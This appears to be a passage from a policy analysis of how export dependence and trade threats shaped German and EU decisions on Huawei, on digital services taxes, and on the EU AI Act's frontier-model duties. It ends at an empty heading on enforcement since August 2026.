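In December 2019, members of Chancellor Angela Merkel's governing coalition were backing a bill to ban "untrustworthy" 5G suppliers, according to TechCentral's *China threatens Germany with retaliation if Huawei is banned* (2019). China's ambassador, Wu Ken, told an audience in Germany that "there will be consequences" if the country excluded Huawei. He pointed out that German manufacturers had sold a quarter of the 28 million cars bought in China the year before, and asked whether China could also call German cars unsafe. Critics took this as a threat, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese ambassador accused of threatening German car industry*.

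Merkel opposed banning any particular company, despite warnings from German intelligence agencies. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, attributed her position partly to fear of Chinese retaliation. But several German telecoms companies also supported Merkel, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Chinese ambassador to Berlin warns of “consequences” for the German car industry*. They had their own reason to oppose a ban, which would have forced them to replace equipment.

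Germany's export figures understate how much its car industry had to lose in China. Most of the roughly seven million German-brand cars sold there each year were made in Chinese factories, so they do not count as German exports, although part of the profit goes to Germany. Volkswagen sold about 40% of its cars in China and could not move its factories out, whereas an exporter shut out of the country can send its goods elsewhere. Export dependence is too narrow a measure for a country whose companies manufacture inside the partner's market.

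In 2021 Germany passed a law that let the interior ministry ban critical components from suppliers it considered untrustworthy, but the ministry did not use the law against Huawei. Germany had relied on Russian gas, so Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made dependence on an authoritarian supplier look much more dangerous. In 2023 the ministry began reviewing the Chinese equipment already in the networks.

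In the July 2024 agreement, Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica promised to remove critical components made by Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese supplier, from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. They must also replace the two companies' management software in the rest of the network by the end of 2029. The antennas and other radio equipment could stay, even though Australia had concluded six years earlier that the edge of a 5G network was no safer than the core. China protested, but it did not carry out the ambassador's warning about German cars.

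Germany has since moved closer to Australia's position. In November 2026 the interior ministry was preparing tighter restrictions, citing the changed security situation, according to the German news report *5G* (2026). A planned security catalogue would classify every function of a 5G base station as critical, and dasTECHNO's *Huawei-Verbot im 5G-Netz* (2026) reported that this could push Huawei and ZTE out of the antenna network as well.

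### The EU's rules on high-risk suppliers

The EU made recommendations in 2020 but left these decisions to its member states, which could ignore them. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a binding law that would require member states to phase out high-risk suppliers in critical infrastructure (The Record, *EU unveils new plans to tackle Huawei, ZTE as China alleges protectionism*). Mobile operators would have at most 36 months after a list of those suppliers is published to remove their components from key parts of the network (Le Monde Informatique, *Cybersecurity Act : l’UE renoncerait à classer la Chine*, 2026).

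The proposal would also have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks, and any supplier with ties to such a country could then count as high-risk. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, formally objected in April. Bermingham reported in *China threatens EU firms over cybersecurity plans targeting Chinese companies* that the ministry used its 30-page submission to threaten reciprocal measures against European companies.

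In late November the member states dropped the power to designate countries. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026) summarises Politico reporting that they did so because they feared Chinese retaliation. China's explicit threat beforehand makes this unusually direct evidence of trade pressure. Fear may not have been the only reason. In July many governments already wanted more national control over designating countries and suppliers (Tar, 2026, *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control*), and a government can want that simply because it dislikes handing decisions to Brussels.

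The governments also gave up less than it appears from the headlines. The draft still allows the EU to ban equipment from individual companies, so Huawei could lose its European customers without anyone officially calling China a threat. The member states seem to have wanted a policy that would protect the networks while giving China less of a public insult to respond to. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries would weaken the EU's influence.

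EU member states and the European Parliament still have to agree on a final text, and they differ on the deadline for removing risky suppliers. Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* reported that member states wanted to take account of the level of risk and the available alternatives. The Parliament wanted to cut the period to two years, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026).

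### Why the two countries differed

Australia's exports were easier to divert to other markets than Germany's car business, but this explains the outcome better than it explains the two countries' choices. Diversion made it easier for the Australian government to hold firm once the restrictions had begun. It can't have been the main reason for excluding Huawei unless ministers predicted its effects much better than commentators did. In 2018 nobody knew how well Australian exporters would cope, and in 2020 many commentators expected severe damage.

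The intelligence agencies' advice probably mattered more. Australia's agencies told ministers they could not make Huawei's equipment safe, and ministers accepted it. German officials disagreed with one another. The head of the federal cybersecurity office, Arne Schönbohm, said in December 2018 that a ban would require evidence and that he had seen none, while the intelligence services warned against trusting Huawei. A chancellor worried about car sales could therefore find an official expert who saw no proof of danger.

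Both countries had a security reason to side with the United States, which was urging its allies to exclude Huawei. Australia belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and had more to lose if American agencies stopped trusting its networks. But Australia acted nine months before the United States moved to keep Huawei out of American networks generally, so it was not simply following orders. In March 2019 the American ambassador in Berlin warned that the United States might share less intelligence with Germany if Huawei helped build its 5G network. Germany still did not ban the company. Dependence on the United States for security pushed both countries towards confronting China, but it might keep an ally quiet about American AI companies.

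Replacing equipment was also cheaper for Australia than for Germany. Telstra, Australia's largest mobile operator, did not rely on Huawei, and the government had already kept the company out of the national broadband network in 2012. But TPG, a smaller operator, abandoned a partly built mobile network designed around Huawei equipment. In Germany, Huawei supplied more than half of the 5G radio network by 2022. Some of the cost of replacing that equipment resulted from the government's delay, because German operators kept installing it while the government was deciding.

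The cost of replacing Chinese equipment now gives operators a strong reason to resist. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, estimated that doing so across the EU would cost up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's estimate (Huang, 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*). The association's members would pay for the work, so its figure may be high. In November 2026, Deutsche Telekom urged the German government to oppose the EU law (Seyfferth, 2026, *Telekom fordert Widerstand gegen den Cyber Security Act*).

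Spain's case suggests that installed equipment can deter a government from confronting China even when it exports little there. Only about 2% of Spain's goods exports go to China, yet it has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks while Germany prepares to remove it. El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026) describes the two countries as the EU members most exposed to Chinese technology suppliers. Spain has also courted Chinese investment, so the cost of new equipment may not be its only motive.

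Exporters had more political weight in Germany than in Australia. Germany's car industry employs about 800,000 people, and the state of Lower Saxony owns a fifth of Volkswagen's voting shares. Australia's largest exporters to China were iron ore miners, whose product China could not easily do without. The farmers and winemakers who did suffer mattered less to the economy, and both main parties supported the Huawei decision.

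Fear for the carmakers probably explains much of Merkel's refusal to act in 2019 and 2020, when the threat was explicit and little 5G equipment was in place. It explains less of the later delay, when operators faced a growing bill for replacing equipment. The carmakers still had influence in October 2024, three months after the agreement on Huawei, when Germany voted against EU duties on Chinese electric cars, as they had urged. But by then Chinese brands were rapidly taking their customers in China, so Germany had less to protect by being lenient with Huawei.

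## Digital services taxes: one American threat, several responses

Australia and Germany differed in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of their exports to China. Digital services taxes allow a closer comparison, because about 30 countries have adopted similar taxes and the United States has threatened many of them with tariffs in response. But governments chose whether and when to tax, and the American threats varied in size and timing, so the comparison is still not an experiment.

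### How the tax works

A digital services tax is a tax on the local revenue of large online companies, most of which are American. International rules generally let a country tax a foreign company's profits only if they come from physical activity within its borders, as the British Treasury's *Digital services tax review report* explains. A search engine with millions of British users and few British staff may therefore owe little tax on its profits in Britain.

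Britain's tax, in force since April 2020, normally takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media and online marketplaces earn from British users, wherever the company books the money. It applies to groups that earn more than £500 million a year worldwide from these activities and more than £25 million from British users. The first £25 million from British users is exempt. The tax raised £944 million in the last financial year, according to a Spectator Australia opinion piece, *Will Britain back down on the digital services tax?* (2026).

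Governments meant these taxes to last only until an international agreement replaced them. Talks on that agreement stalled, and in early 2025 the United States said it would pull out, according to TaxWatch, a British group that investigates corporate tax.

The main American complaint is that the taxes single out American companies. In Britain, 28% of the groups that paid in 2023/24 had their headquarters outside the United States, according to tax-office data obtained by TaxWatch and reported by The Canary, a British news site. Spectator Australia, which agrees with the complaint, is therefore wrong that every company above the British threshold is American. But the 28% is a share of the groups that paid, not of the money collected. Britain's National Audit Office found that five groups paid about 90% of the tax in its first year, so American companies could easily be paying nearly all of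 it, even though the law never mentions nationality.

### Four governments under threat

As before, the export figures are rounded national statistics for goods only, since tariffs do not apply to services.

| Country | Share of goods exports going to the US | Value of those exports as a share of GDP | Revenue at stake | Threat | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–21 | about 8% | just under 2% | about €280 million for 2019 | 100% tariffs on $2.4 billion of goods, later 25% on $1.3 billion | Collection postponed, then resumed; tariffs never took effect |
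| India, 2025 | about 20% | just over 2% | roughly $400 million in 2023–24, including a second levy it had already ended | Broad new tariffs due in April 2025 | Levy withdrawn |
| Canada, 2025 | about 76% | about 19% | C$7.2 billion over five years (forecast) | Trade talks ended; new tariff promised within a week | Tax dropped two days later |
| United Kingdom, 2025–26 | about 16% | about 2% | £944 million a year | 100% tariff on all goods | Tax kept, but the government has signalled it may reconsider |

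France passed a 3% tax in July 2019. USTR had already opened a Section 301 investigation, and in December it found that the tax discriminated against American companies. It proposed tariffs of up to 100% on French goods including champagne, cheese and handbags. In January 2020 the two presidents agreed a truce, under which France postponed collection until the end of the year. USTR then settled on a 25% tariff on cosmetics, soap and handbags but suspended it before it took effect. France resumed collection in late 2020, and in January 2021 USTR made the suspension indefinite. Later that year the United States dropped the tariff in a settlement that let France and four other European countries keep their taxes until the international agreement took effect.

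France kept its tax and conceded only a delay. It has been more careful about raising the rate. In October 2025 the National Assembly voted to double it to 6%, although the economy minister had warned of American retaliation. The increase never became law, but the American threat may not have been decisive, because the whole budget was in trouble that autumn. The rate was still 3% in June 2026.

India had charged foreign companies 6% on online advertising since 2016. It abolished the levy from 1 April 2025, the day before President Trump was due to announce new tariffs on most of the world. The finance minister cited international economic uncertainty, and India was about to negotiate a trade deal with Washington. India also had a domestic reason to end the levy, because Indian advertisers complained that platforms passed the cost on to them. It had already ended a 2% levy on online sales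 in August 2024, before Trump's re-election. The advertising levy was harder to defend than the British tax, since it applied only to foreign companies.

Canada's reversal was the most abrupt. Its 3% tax became law in June 2024 but covered revenue back to 2022, so the first payment, due on 30 June 2025, would have been unusually large. American industry groups put it at about $2 billion. On 27 June Trump ended trade talks with Canada and promised to announce a new tariff within seven days. On the evening of 29 June the Canadian government said it would drop the tax, and the talks resumed. Canada had kept the tax despite years of opposition from Canadian business groups and a formal trade dispute that the Biden administration began in 2024. It then agreed to drop it within about two days of losing the talks, which is very clear evidence of trade pressure.

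Britain signed a trade deal with the United States in May 2025 and kept its digital services tax. The prime minister, Keir Starmer, seemed less sure of this than the government's announcement suggested. A second TaxWatch briefing recounts that, a day after saying the tax "remains unchanged", the government would not promise to leave it out of later talks on digital trade. That November the Treasury published its review of the tax and said it would stay until a global alternative existed, according to City AM's *Big Tech pays up as Reeves keeps digital tax*.

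### The threat of 100% tariffs

Trump returned to the British tax in April 2026, threatening a "big tariff" that would be "equal or greater than" what Britain collected, as LBC (2026) reported. A tariff that only matched the tax would have been mild. Britain sells about £60 billion of goods a year to the United States, so a rate of about 1.6% would raise the same amount. The Treasury replied that the tax was "fair" and "proportionate", according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026). The tax may not have been the only grievance, since LBC also reported that relations had worsened after Starmer ruled out joining the conflict in the Middle East.

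The next threat was about 60 times as large. On 26 June, a day after the EU gave final approval to its trade deal with Washington, Trump wrote that any country imposing a digital services tax would face a 100% tariff on everything it sold to the United States. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that the tariff would override existing trade deals and that he would impose it immediately "if they proceed".

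It was unclear which countries Trump was threatening. In his post, he complained about European countries that were close to introducing a tax, and Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* took it as a warning against new taxes. Stan (2026), in *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*, read it more broadly, as a threat to any country that kept one, which would include France, Italy, Spain and Britain.

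The European Commission said the taxes applied to all large companies regardless of origin, and the EU would "respond swiftly and decisively" to any tariffs. China Daily's *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026) adds that Trump had threatened a 100% tariff on French wine shortly before. Austria has had a 5% digital tax since 2020, and Germany began drafting one in late 2025.

In August the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told *The Times* that the threat applied to the existing British tax and was "not a bluff", but that he was setting no deadline. According to the interview, published in Russian translation as ИноСМИ's *Британия не на шутку разозлила Трампа* (2026), the administration had done nothing to carry out the June threat, and British negotiators had earlier called the tax a red line. A day later Andy Burnham's new government signalled that it was willing to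 reconsider the tax (Ventura, 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*).

Lobbying had been building on both sides. *UK firms ‘bracing for change’ as Trump revives tariff threat* (Koopman, 2026) reported that British business groups warned in June that the dispute could cost manufacturers billions. Trade associations for the largest American technology companies, including their British representatives, had backed American retaliation in 2025. In September 2026, charities and campaigners asked Burnham in a letter to keep the tax and extend it to AI companies (Tax Justice UK, *Don’t cave in to Trump on digital services tax*, 2026).

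By early December 2026 the United States had apparently not imposed the 100% tariff on anyone. Its latest proposal for the EU, a 15% tariff, resulted from the November findings on excess manufacturing capacity. The public can comment until 5 January 2027, according to Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026).

### What the Supreme Court changed

When Canada gave way in June 2025, Trump could change a country's tariff overnight. He was using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports during a declared emergency. A trade court had ruled in May that the law did not authorise his tariffs, but they stayed in force while the government appealed, so Canada could not count on the courts to help it in time. An appeals court agreed with the trade court in August, and the tariffs still stayed in force during a further appeal.

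The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling ended the use of the emergency law for tariffs. Within hours, Trump imposed a 10% tariff on all countries under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section caps tariffs at 15% and limits them to 150 days unless Congress votes to extend them. The Section 122 tariffs expired in July, and the Section 301 tariffs replaced them.

None of the remaining laws fits the June threat well, so an immediate 100% tariff on all of a country's goods would probably be illegal. Section 301 might allow a 100% tariff, but not an immediate one, though USTR would have a head start because it investigated the French, British and several other digital taxes between 2019 and 2021. A 1930 law allows tariffs on countries that discriminate against American commerce, but only up to 50%, and no president has ever used it.

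Britain was still vulnerable after the ruling. Greer also threatened to cancel the 2025 trade deal, which had cut American tariffs on British cars and steel. Those tariffs rest on a national security law that the Supreme Court's ruling did not affect, so Trump could quickly restore the higher rates. He has also been willing to impose very high tariffs on particular products. Spectator Australia cites the 100% tariffs on generic medicines and drones in the summer of 2026. A British minister could therefore reasonably worry about the car factories even after dismissing the threat to all exports.

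### Why some governments gave way

Export dependence helps explain why Canada gave way. Its goods exports to the United States are worth about 19% of its GDP, roughly nine times the figure for the other three countries, and much of what it sells travels by pipeline, rail or truck to customers it would struggle to replace. But export dependence does not explain why India gave way in 2025 and Britain did not, since each country's goods exports to the United States are worth about 2% of its GDP.

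Comparing exports with tax revenue explains the responses somewhat better. For every pound the tax raises, Britain sells about £60 of goods to the United States. The ratio is at least 200 for India and about 400 for Canada, so the two governments that gave way had the least revenue to protect relative to the trade they were risking. But France did not give way, though its ratio in 2019 was about 150, closer to India's than to Britain's. Resisting was easier for France because the American tariffs would have covered only a small part of its exports and the EU had promised to respond jointly.

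The deadlines probably mattered as well. Canada had a week, and India knew when the April tariffs were coming, whereas USTR kept suspending its tariffs on France and Greer declined to give Britain a date. A government without a deadline can keep negotiating while it collects the tax. Canada also had no revenue to lose yet because nobody had paid the tax, whereas Britain's had been part of the budget for five years.

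Britain was also less of a target in 2025. By American figures, the United States sells more goods to Britain than it buys, so an administration preoccupied with trade deficits had less to complain about. Britain also had other concessions to offer, such as access for American beef and ethanol. Four countries are too few to determine how much each of these differences contributed.

Canada and India gained little by dropping their digital services taxes. In August 2025 Trump raised the tariff on Canadian goods not covered by the North American trade agreement from 25% to 35%, and in October he broke off trade talks with Canada again over a television advertisement. India faced tariffs of 50% by the end of that August, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil. Both countries might have been treated worse if they had kept their taxes, but their experience gives other governments less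 reason to expect that a concession will settle a dispute.

Threats may also have kept some taxes from becoming law. New Zealand dropped its digital tax bill in May 2025 and said it would wait for an international solution. Greer told *The Times* that countries besides Canada had refrained from going further. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. If it is true, the four cases understate the effect of the threats.

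### A tax compared with a safety rule

The American government may not see much difference between a digital services tax and an AI safety law. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs over digital regulation as well as taxes, calling both "designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology", as quoted by Coates (2026), in *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax*. A law on frontier AI would invite the same complaint as the tax, since any threshold high enough to spare small developers would catch mostly American and Chinese ones. The law could also cost developers more than the tax does. If a safety test delays a model's release in Britain by a month, the developer loses about 8% of a year's sales of that model there, whereas Britain's tax takes 2% of a search engine's British revenue.

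A digital tax and an AI safety rule are less alike for the government that has to decide. Britain could replace the £944 million from its digital tax, about 0.03% of its GDP, by raising another tax slightly, but it has no such substitute for testing a dangerous model. Governments also said from the start that they would give up their digital taxes in return for an international agreement, so they already saw the taxes as negotiable. A government that believed an AI system could kill large numbers of people should resist American pressure for longer than Canada did over a tax.

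On the other hand, a digital tax has a powerful defender in the finance ministry, which receives the money every year and knows exactly how much it would lose. The tax is also popular in Britain, where 64% of people with a view opposed using it as a bargaining chip, according to a poll reported by The Canary. By contrast, nobody can point to the accidents a safety rule has prevented, and the ministry responsible for AI is often also responsible for attracting AI investment. In the last week of a trade negotiation, a government could well find a safety rule easier to give up than a digital tax, at least until there has been a serious accident.

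## The European Union's AI Act and American trade pressure

The EU has already had to decide whether to give up an AI safety rule during trade negotiations. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and imposes duties on the developers of frontier AI, most of which are American. The United States is also the EU's largest export market. Since early 2025, the Trump administration has attacked European digital rules and threatened tariffs over some of them. The EU has since delayed a large part of the Act but kept the duties on frontier models, which the European Commission began enforcing in August 2026.

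### The duties and the Commission's powers

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. A system is a finished application, such as software that ranks job applicants. Most of the duties on systems concern "high-risk" uses in areas such as employment, health care and policing. A general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT‑5, can do many different tasks, and other companies build systems on it. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that national authorities enforce the rules on high-risk systems, while the Commission alone enforces the rules on models.

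Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The duties that matter for AI safety apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks developers must address, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

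Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties in steps, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes. It can first demand documents and other information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, who may ask for the source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). Before that, the Commission can accept binding promises from the developer and close the matter, much as it does in competition cases.

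Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* applies the same ceiling to a developer that withholds information. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The Commission has had the procedures it needs to pursue a case since 10 August, when a regulation on evaluations and fines came into force, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. According to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*, the Commission will not have full powers until August 2027 over models that were on the market before August 2025. Developers replace their best models so often that this exempts few of today's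 most advanced models.

### The exports at stake

The EU sold about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. It depends on the American market slightly more than Britain does and far less than Canada does, but dependence varies widely among its members. The figures below are rounded from official statistics for 2024.

| Exporter | Share of goods exports going to the US | Value of those exports as a share of GDP |
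|---|---|---|
| EU as a whole (counting only exports that leave the EU) | about 21% | about 3% |
| Ireland | about 32% | about 13% |
| Germany | about 10% | just under 4% |
| Italy | about 10% | about 3% |
| France | about 8% | under 2% |

Ireland has the most to lose from a tariff and hosts the European headquarters of many American technology companies. But much of what it exports is medicine that American drug companies make there, so a tariff would hurt those companies too.

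Trade worries can easily influence how the EU enforces the Act, because the same commissioners are responsible for negotiating trade for all 27 members and for enforcing the rules on frontier models. In many countries, a trade ministry would have to persuade a separate regulator to hold back. But most EU members also rely on the United States for defence and have needed its help in supporting Ukraine, so a commissioner might want to avoid a quarrel with Washington for reasons unrelated to exports.

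### What the United States has threatened, and over which rules

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Ten days later Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that hit American technology companies. In April the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to a draft code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements for AI models.

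The Commission published the code in July anyway, during the last weeks of trade talks in which Trump was threatening a 30% tariff on European goods from 1 August. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, while Meta refused. Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, reached a deal on 27 July that set a 15% tariff on most European goods. The obligations on frontier models took effect six days later, on schedule. The EU kept them when it was under the most pressure to drop them, although keeping them risked little at that point because the Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

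The two sides published the terms in a joint statement that August. They promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make companies such as Netflix pay for the traffic they generate. The statement does not mention the AI Act. It also omits the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers harmful content on large platforms, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which covers competition between them. It does include explicit EU promises about a law on human rights and environmental damage in companies' supply chains. This contrast supports the Commission's claim that it had kept its digital laws out of the deal, though "unjustified digital trade barriers" is vague enough that American officials could raise those laws again.

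In November 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers in Brussels that the United States could lower its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU took a more balanced approach to digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail.

On 5 December the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the DSA. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that it obstructed researchers seeking data. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the fine an attack on the American people. Eleven days later USTR threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. Just before Christmas the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, among them Thierry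 Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the DSA. A visa ban does almost no harm to the United States, exporters cannot escape it by selling to other markets, and it gives officials a personal reason to avoid the next confrontation.

The European Parliament still had to approve the tariff cuts the EU had promised in the trade deal. It suspended work on them in January 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs on European countries that opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, and paused again after the Supreme Court struck down his emergency tariffs in February. The EU gave final approval on 25 June, but Trump threatened a 100% tariff over digital services taxes the next day.

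In July a group of American lawmakers wrote to Trump urging him to open a Section 301 case against the EU over the DMA and the DSA, which they said fell unfairly on companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Three days after news of the letter, Trump promised to investigate EU fines, but he has not yet done so. The US renewed its pressure in August over different issues. *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Washington thought the EU had not weakened its supply-chain laws enough and accused Brussels of helping China evade tariffs.

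Most of these threats were about social media, competition, taxes and supply chains. The duties on frontier models hardly come up, except in the April 2025 letter. Perhaps the Trump administration cares less about safety testing than about fines on Google. It may also have had little to retaliate against, because the Commission has not yet fined an AI developer under the Act. If the Commission is going easy on frontier developers because of trade, it is acting mostly in anticipation of American pressure over those duties rather than in response to it.

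### The American argument against the Act

Nagrath (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that American companies will bear most of the cost of complying with the Act. Nagrath wrote the paper for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies. The Act applies to any developer whose models reach users in the EU. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots receive more than 95% of European chatbot traffic.

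Nagrath also objects to basing fines on worldwide turnover, because a fine for an AI violation then depends partly on revenue from unrelated businesses. Microsoft had a turnover of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and it put its AI revenue at about $13 billion a year. Chinese companies have 0.03% of European chatbot traffic and so escape nearly all the burden. They can spend the money they save on research and on winning customers in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. Nagrath wants the EU to simplify its rules and work more closely with Washington.

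The complaint about turnover has some merit for diversified companies. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on models would cost Microsoft about $8.5 billion, almost two-thirds of that AI revenue. (Nagrath quotes a ceiling of 7%, but that applies to banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.) The complaint is much weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn nearly all their money from AI. And a fine based only on European AI sales might be too small to matter to a company of Microsoft's size.

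The comparison with China is weaker. American companies pay more because they have almost the entire European market, and a Chinese developer that replaced them would face the same duties, so the comparison is poor evidence that the Act discriminates. It might still be enough for Section 301, which does not require discrimination.

Nagrath's figures also point to a reason for caution unrelated to exports. In Germany, more than 76% of companies that use AI rely on American models. If the Commission withdrew a leading American model from the market, European companies would be among the first to suffer, and Mistral could not easily replace it for all of them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) lists weaker leverage in enforcement among the risks of depending on foreign digital infrastructure. This dependence makes the Commission's strongest power, withdrawing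 a model, the hardest to use. Fines are easier because a developer can pay one and keep serving its customers.

### Why the EU has not used its anti-coercion instrument

The EU has a law for responding to economic threats, the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023. Under this law, a foreign government engages in coercion when it uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a particular decision. A tariff threat meant to stop the Commission from enforcing the AI Act would clearly meet that definition.

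The Commission first examines the case, normally for up to four months. It then asks the member states to confirm that the foreign government is using coercion, which takes a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The EU then tries to negotiate, and can retaliate only if that fails. Its options go well beyond tariffs and include restricting American companies' access to public contracts, limiting trade in services and suspending some intellectual property rights. The EU buys more services from the United States than it sells there, so its strongest leverage is over companies such as Google and Amazon.

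The EU has apparently never used its Anti-Coercion Instrument. It came closest in January 2026, when French President Emmanuel Macron called for its use in response to Trump's tariff threats over Greenland. Trump withdrew the threats within days. The prospect of European retaliation may have contributed, but financial markets had also fallen sharply and NATO was offering talks on Arctic security.

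The procedure is slow compared with the threats it is meant to deter. In 2025 Trump could raise a tariff overnight, while the EU would have needed months to reach a vote. A more serious obstacle is that dependence on exports, which makes the EU vulnerable to threats, also makes its members reluctant to vote for a response. Governments with large exports to the United States, such as those of Ireland, Germany and Italy, have preferred to negotiate because they fear that Trump would answer European retaliation with higher tariffs or less support for Ukraine. Restrictions on American cloud services would also hurt the European companies that depend on them.

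### The Digital Omnibus and the delayed rules

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The Parliament adopted it in June 2026. It mainly postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which had been due to start in August 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and policing | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
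| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties on general-purpose and frontier models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

Some evidence connects the delay to American pressure. Shortly before the proposal, the Express Tribune's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025) reported that the Commission was considering the change after sustained pressure from businesses and the Trump administration. The timing is also consistent with American influence. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause in early July 2025, the trade deal followed at the end of that month, and by November the Commission was proposing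 a delay of more than a year.

But European companies were also asking for a delay. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. The EU AI Act Newsletter reported that Germany had joined the countries with concerns about the Act's effect on European AI, and that Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in the parts not yet in force. The wider campaign to make Europe more competitive began before Trump returned to office. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published an influential report in September 2024 that blamed heavy regulation for part of Europe's economic weakness.

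Even a government with no exports to the United States would have had trouble enforcing the high-risk rules in August 2026. Standards bodies were late in producing the technical standards that companies rely on to learn, for example, how to test a medical system for errors. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* describes this slow progress, along with delays in setting up national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin.

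The EU's choice of what to delay is better evidence of its motives than the timing. It left alone the duties on frontier models, which fall mainly on American companies and would have been the obvious concession if American pressure had been decisive. It did so even though the European executives had asked for a pause in those duties too. The Omnibus also gave the Commission more power over American developers by putting its AI Office in charge of systems that a company builds on its own model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*, negotiations between the Parliament and the member states first broke down over machinery and medical devices. European manufacturers have a great deal at stake in both industries.

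American companies also benefit from the delay, which weakens this evidence. Nagrath argues that they supply most of Europe's high-risk systems, citing Palantir's software for police forces in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. But Lutnick linked digital rules to steel tariffs five days after the Commission published its proposal, so the delay evidently did not satisfy Washington.

Whether the delay will help European companies is a separate matter. Carnegie Endowment (2025) identifies underfunding, fragmented markets and reliance on foreign infrastructure as the main obstacles. Another issue of The EU AI Act Newsletter argues that rules not yet in force can hardly explain why Europe is behind in AI. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding but the amendments mostly cosmetic, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules without fixing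 them. Still, officials can delay a law because they sincerely believe it harms their own industry, even if they are wrong.

American pressure probably made the delay easier to agree on and may have led to agreement some months sooner. But European lobbying and the missing standards would probably have caused most of the delay anyway.

An earlier retreat looks similar. In February 2025, on the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for damage caused by AI. It must have made the decision before the speech, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, attributed it to competitiveness rather than American pressure. But officials had known for months that Trump was coming back, so they may have held back partly because they expected such pressure.

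### Enforcement since August 2026

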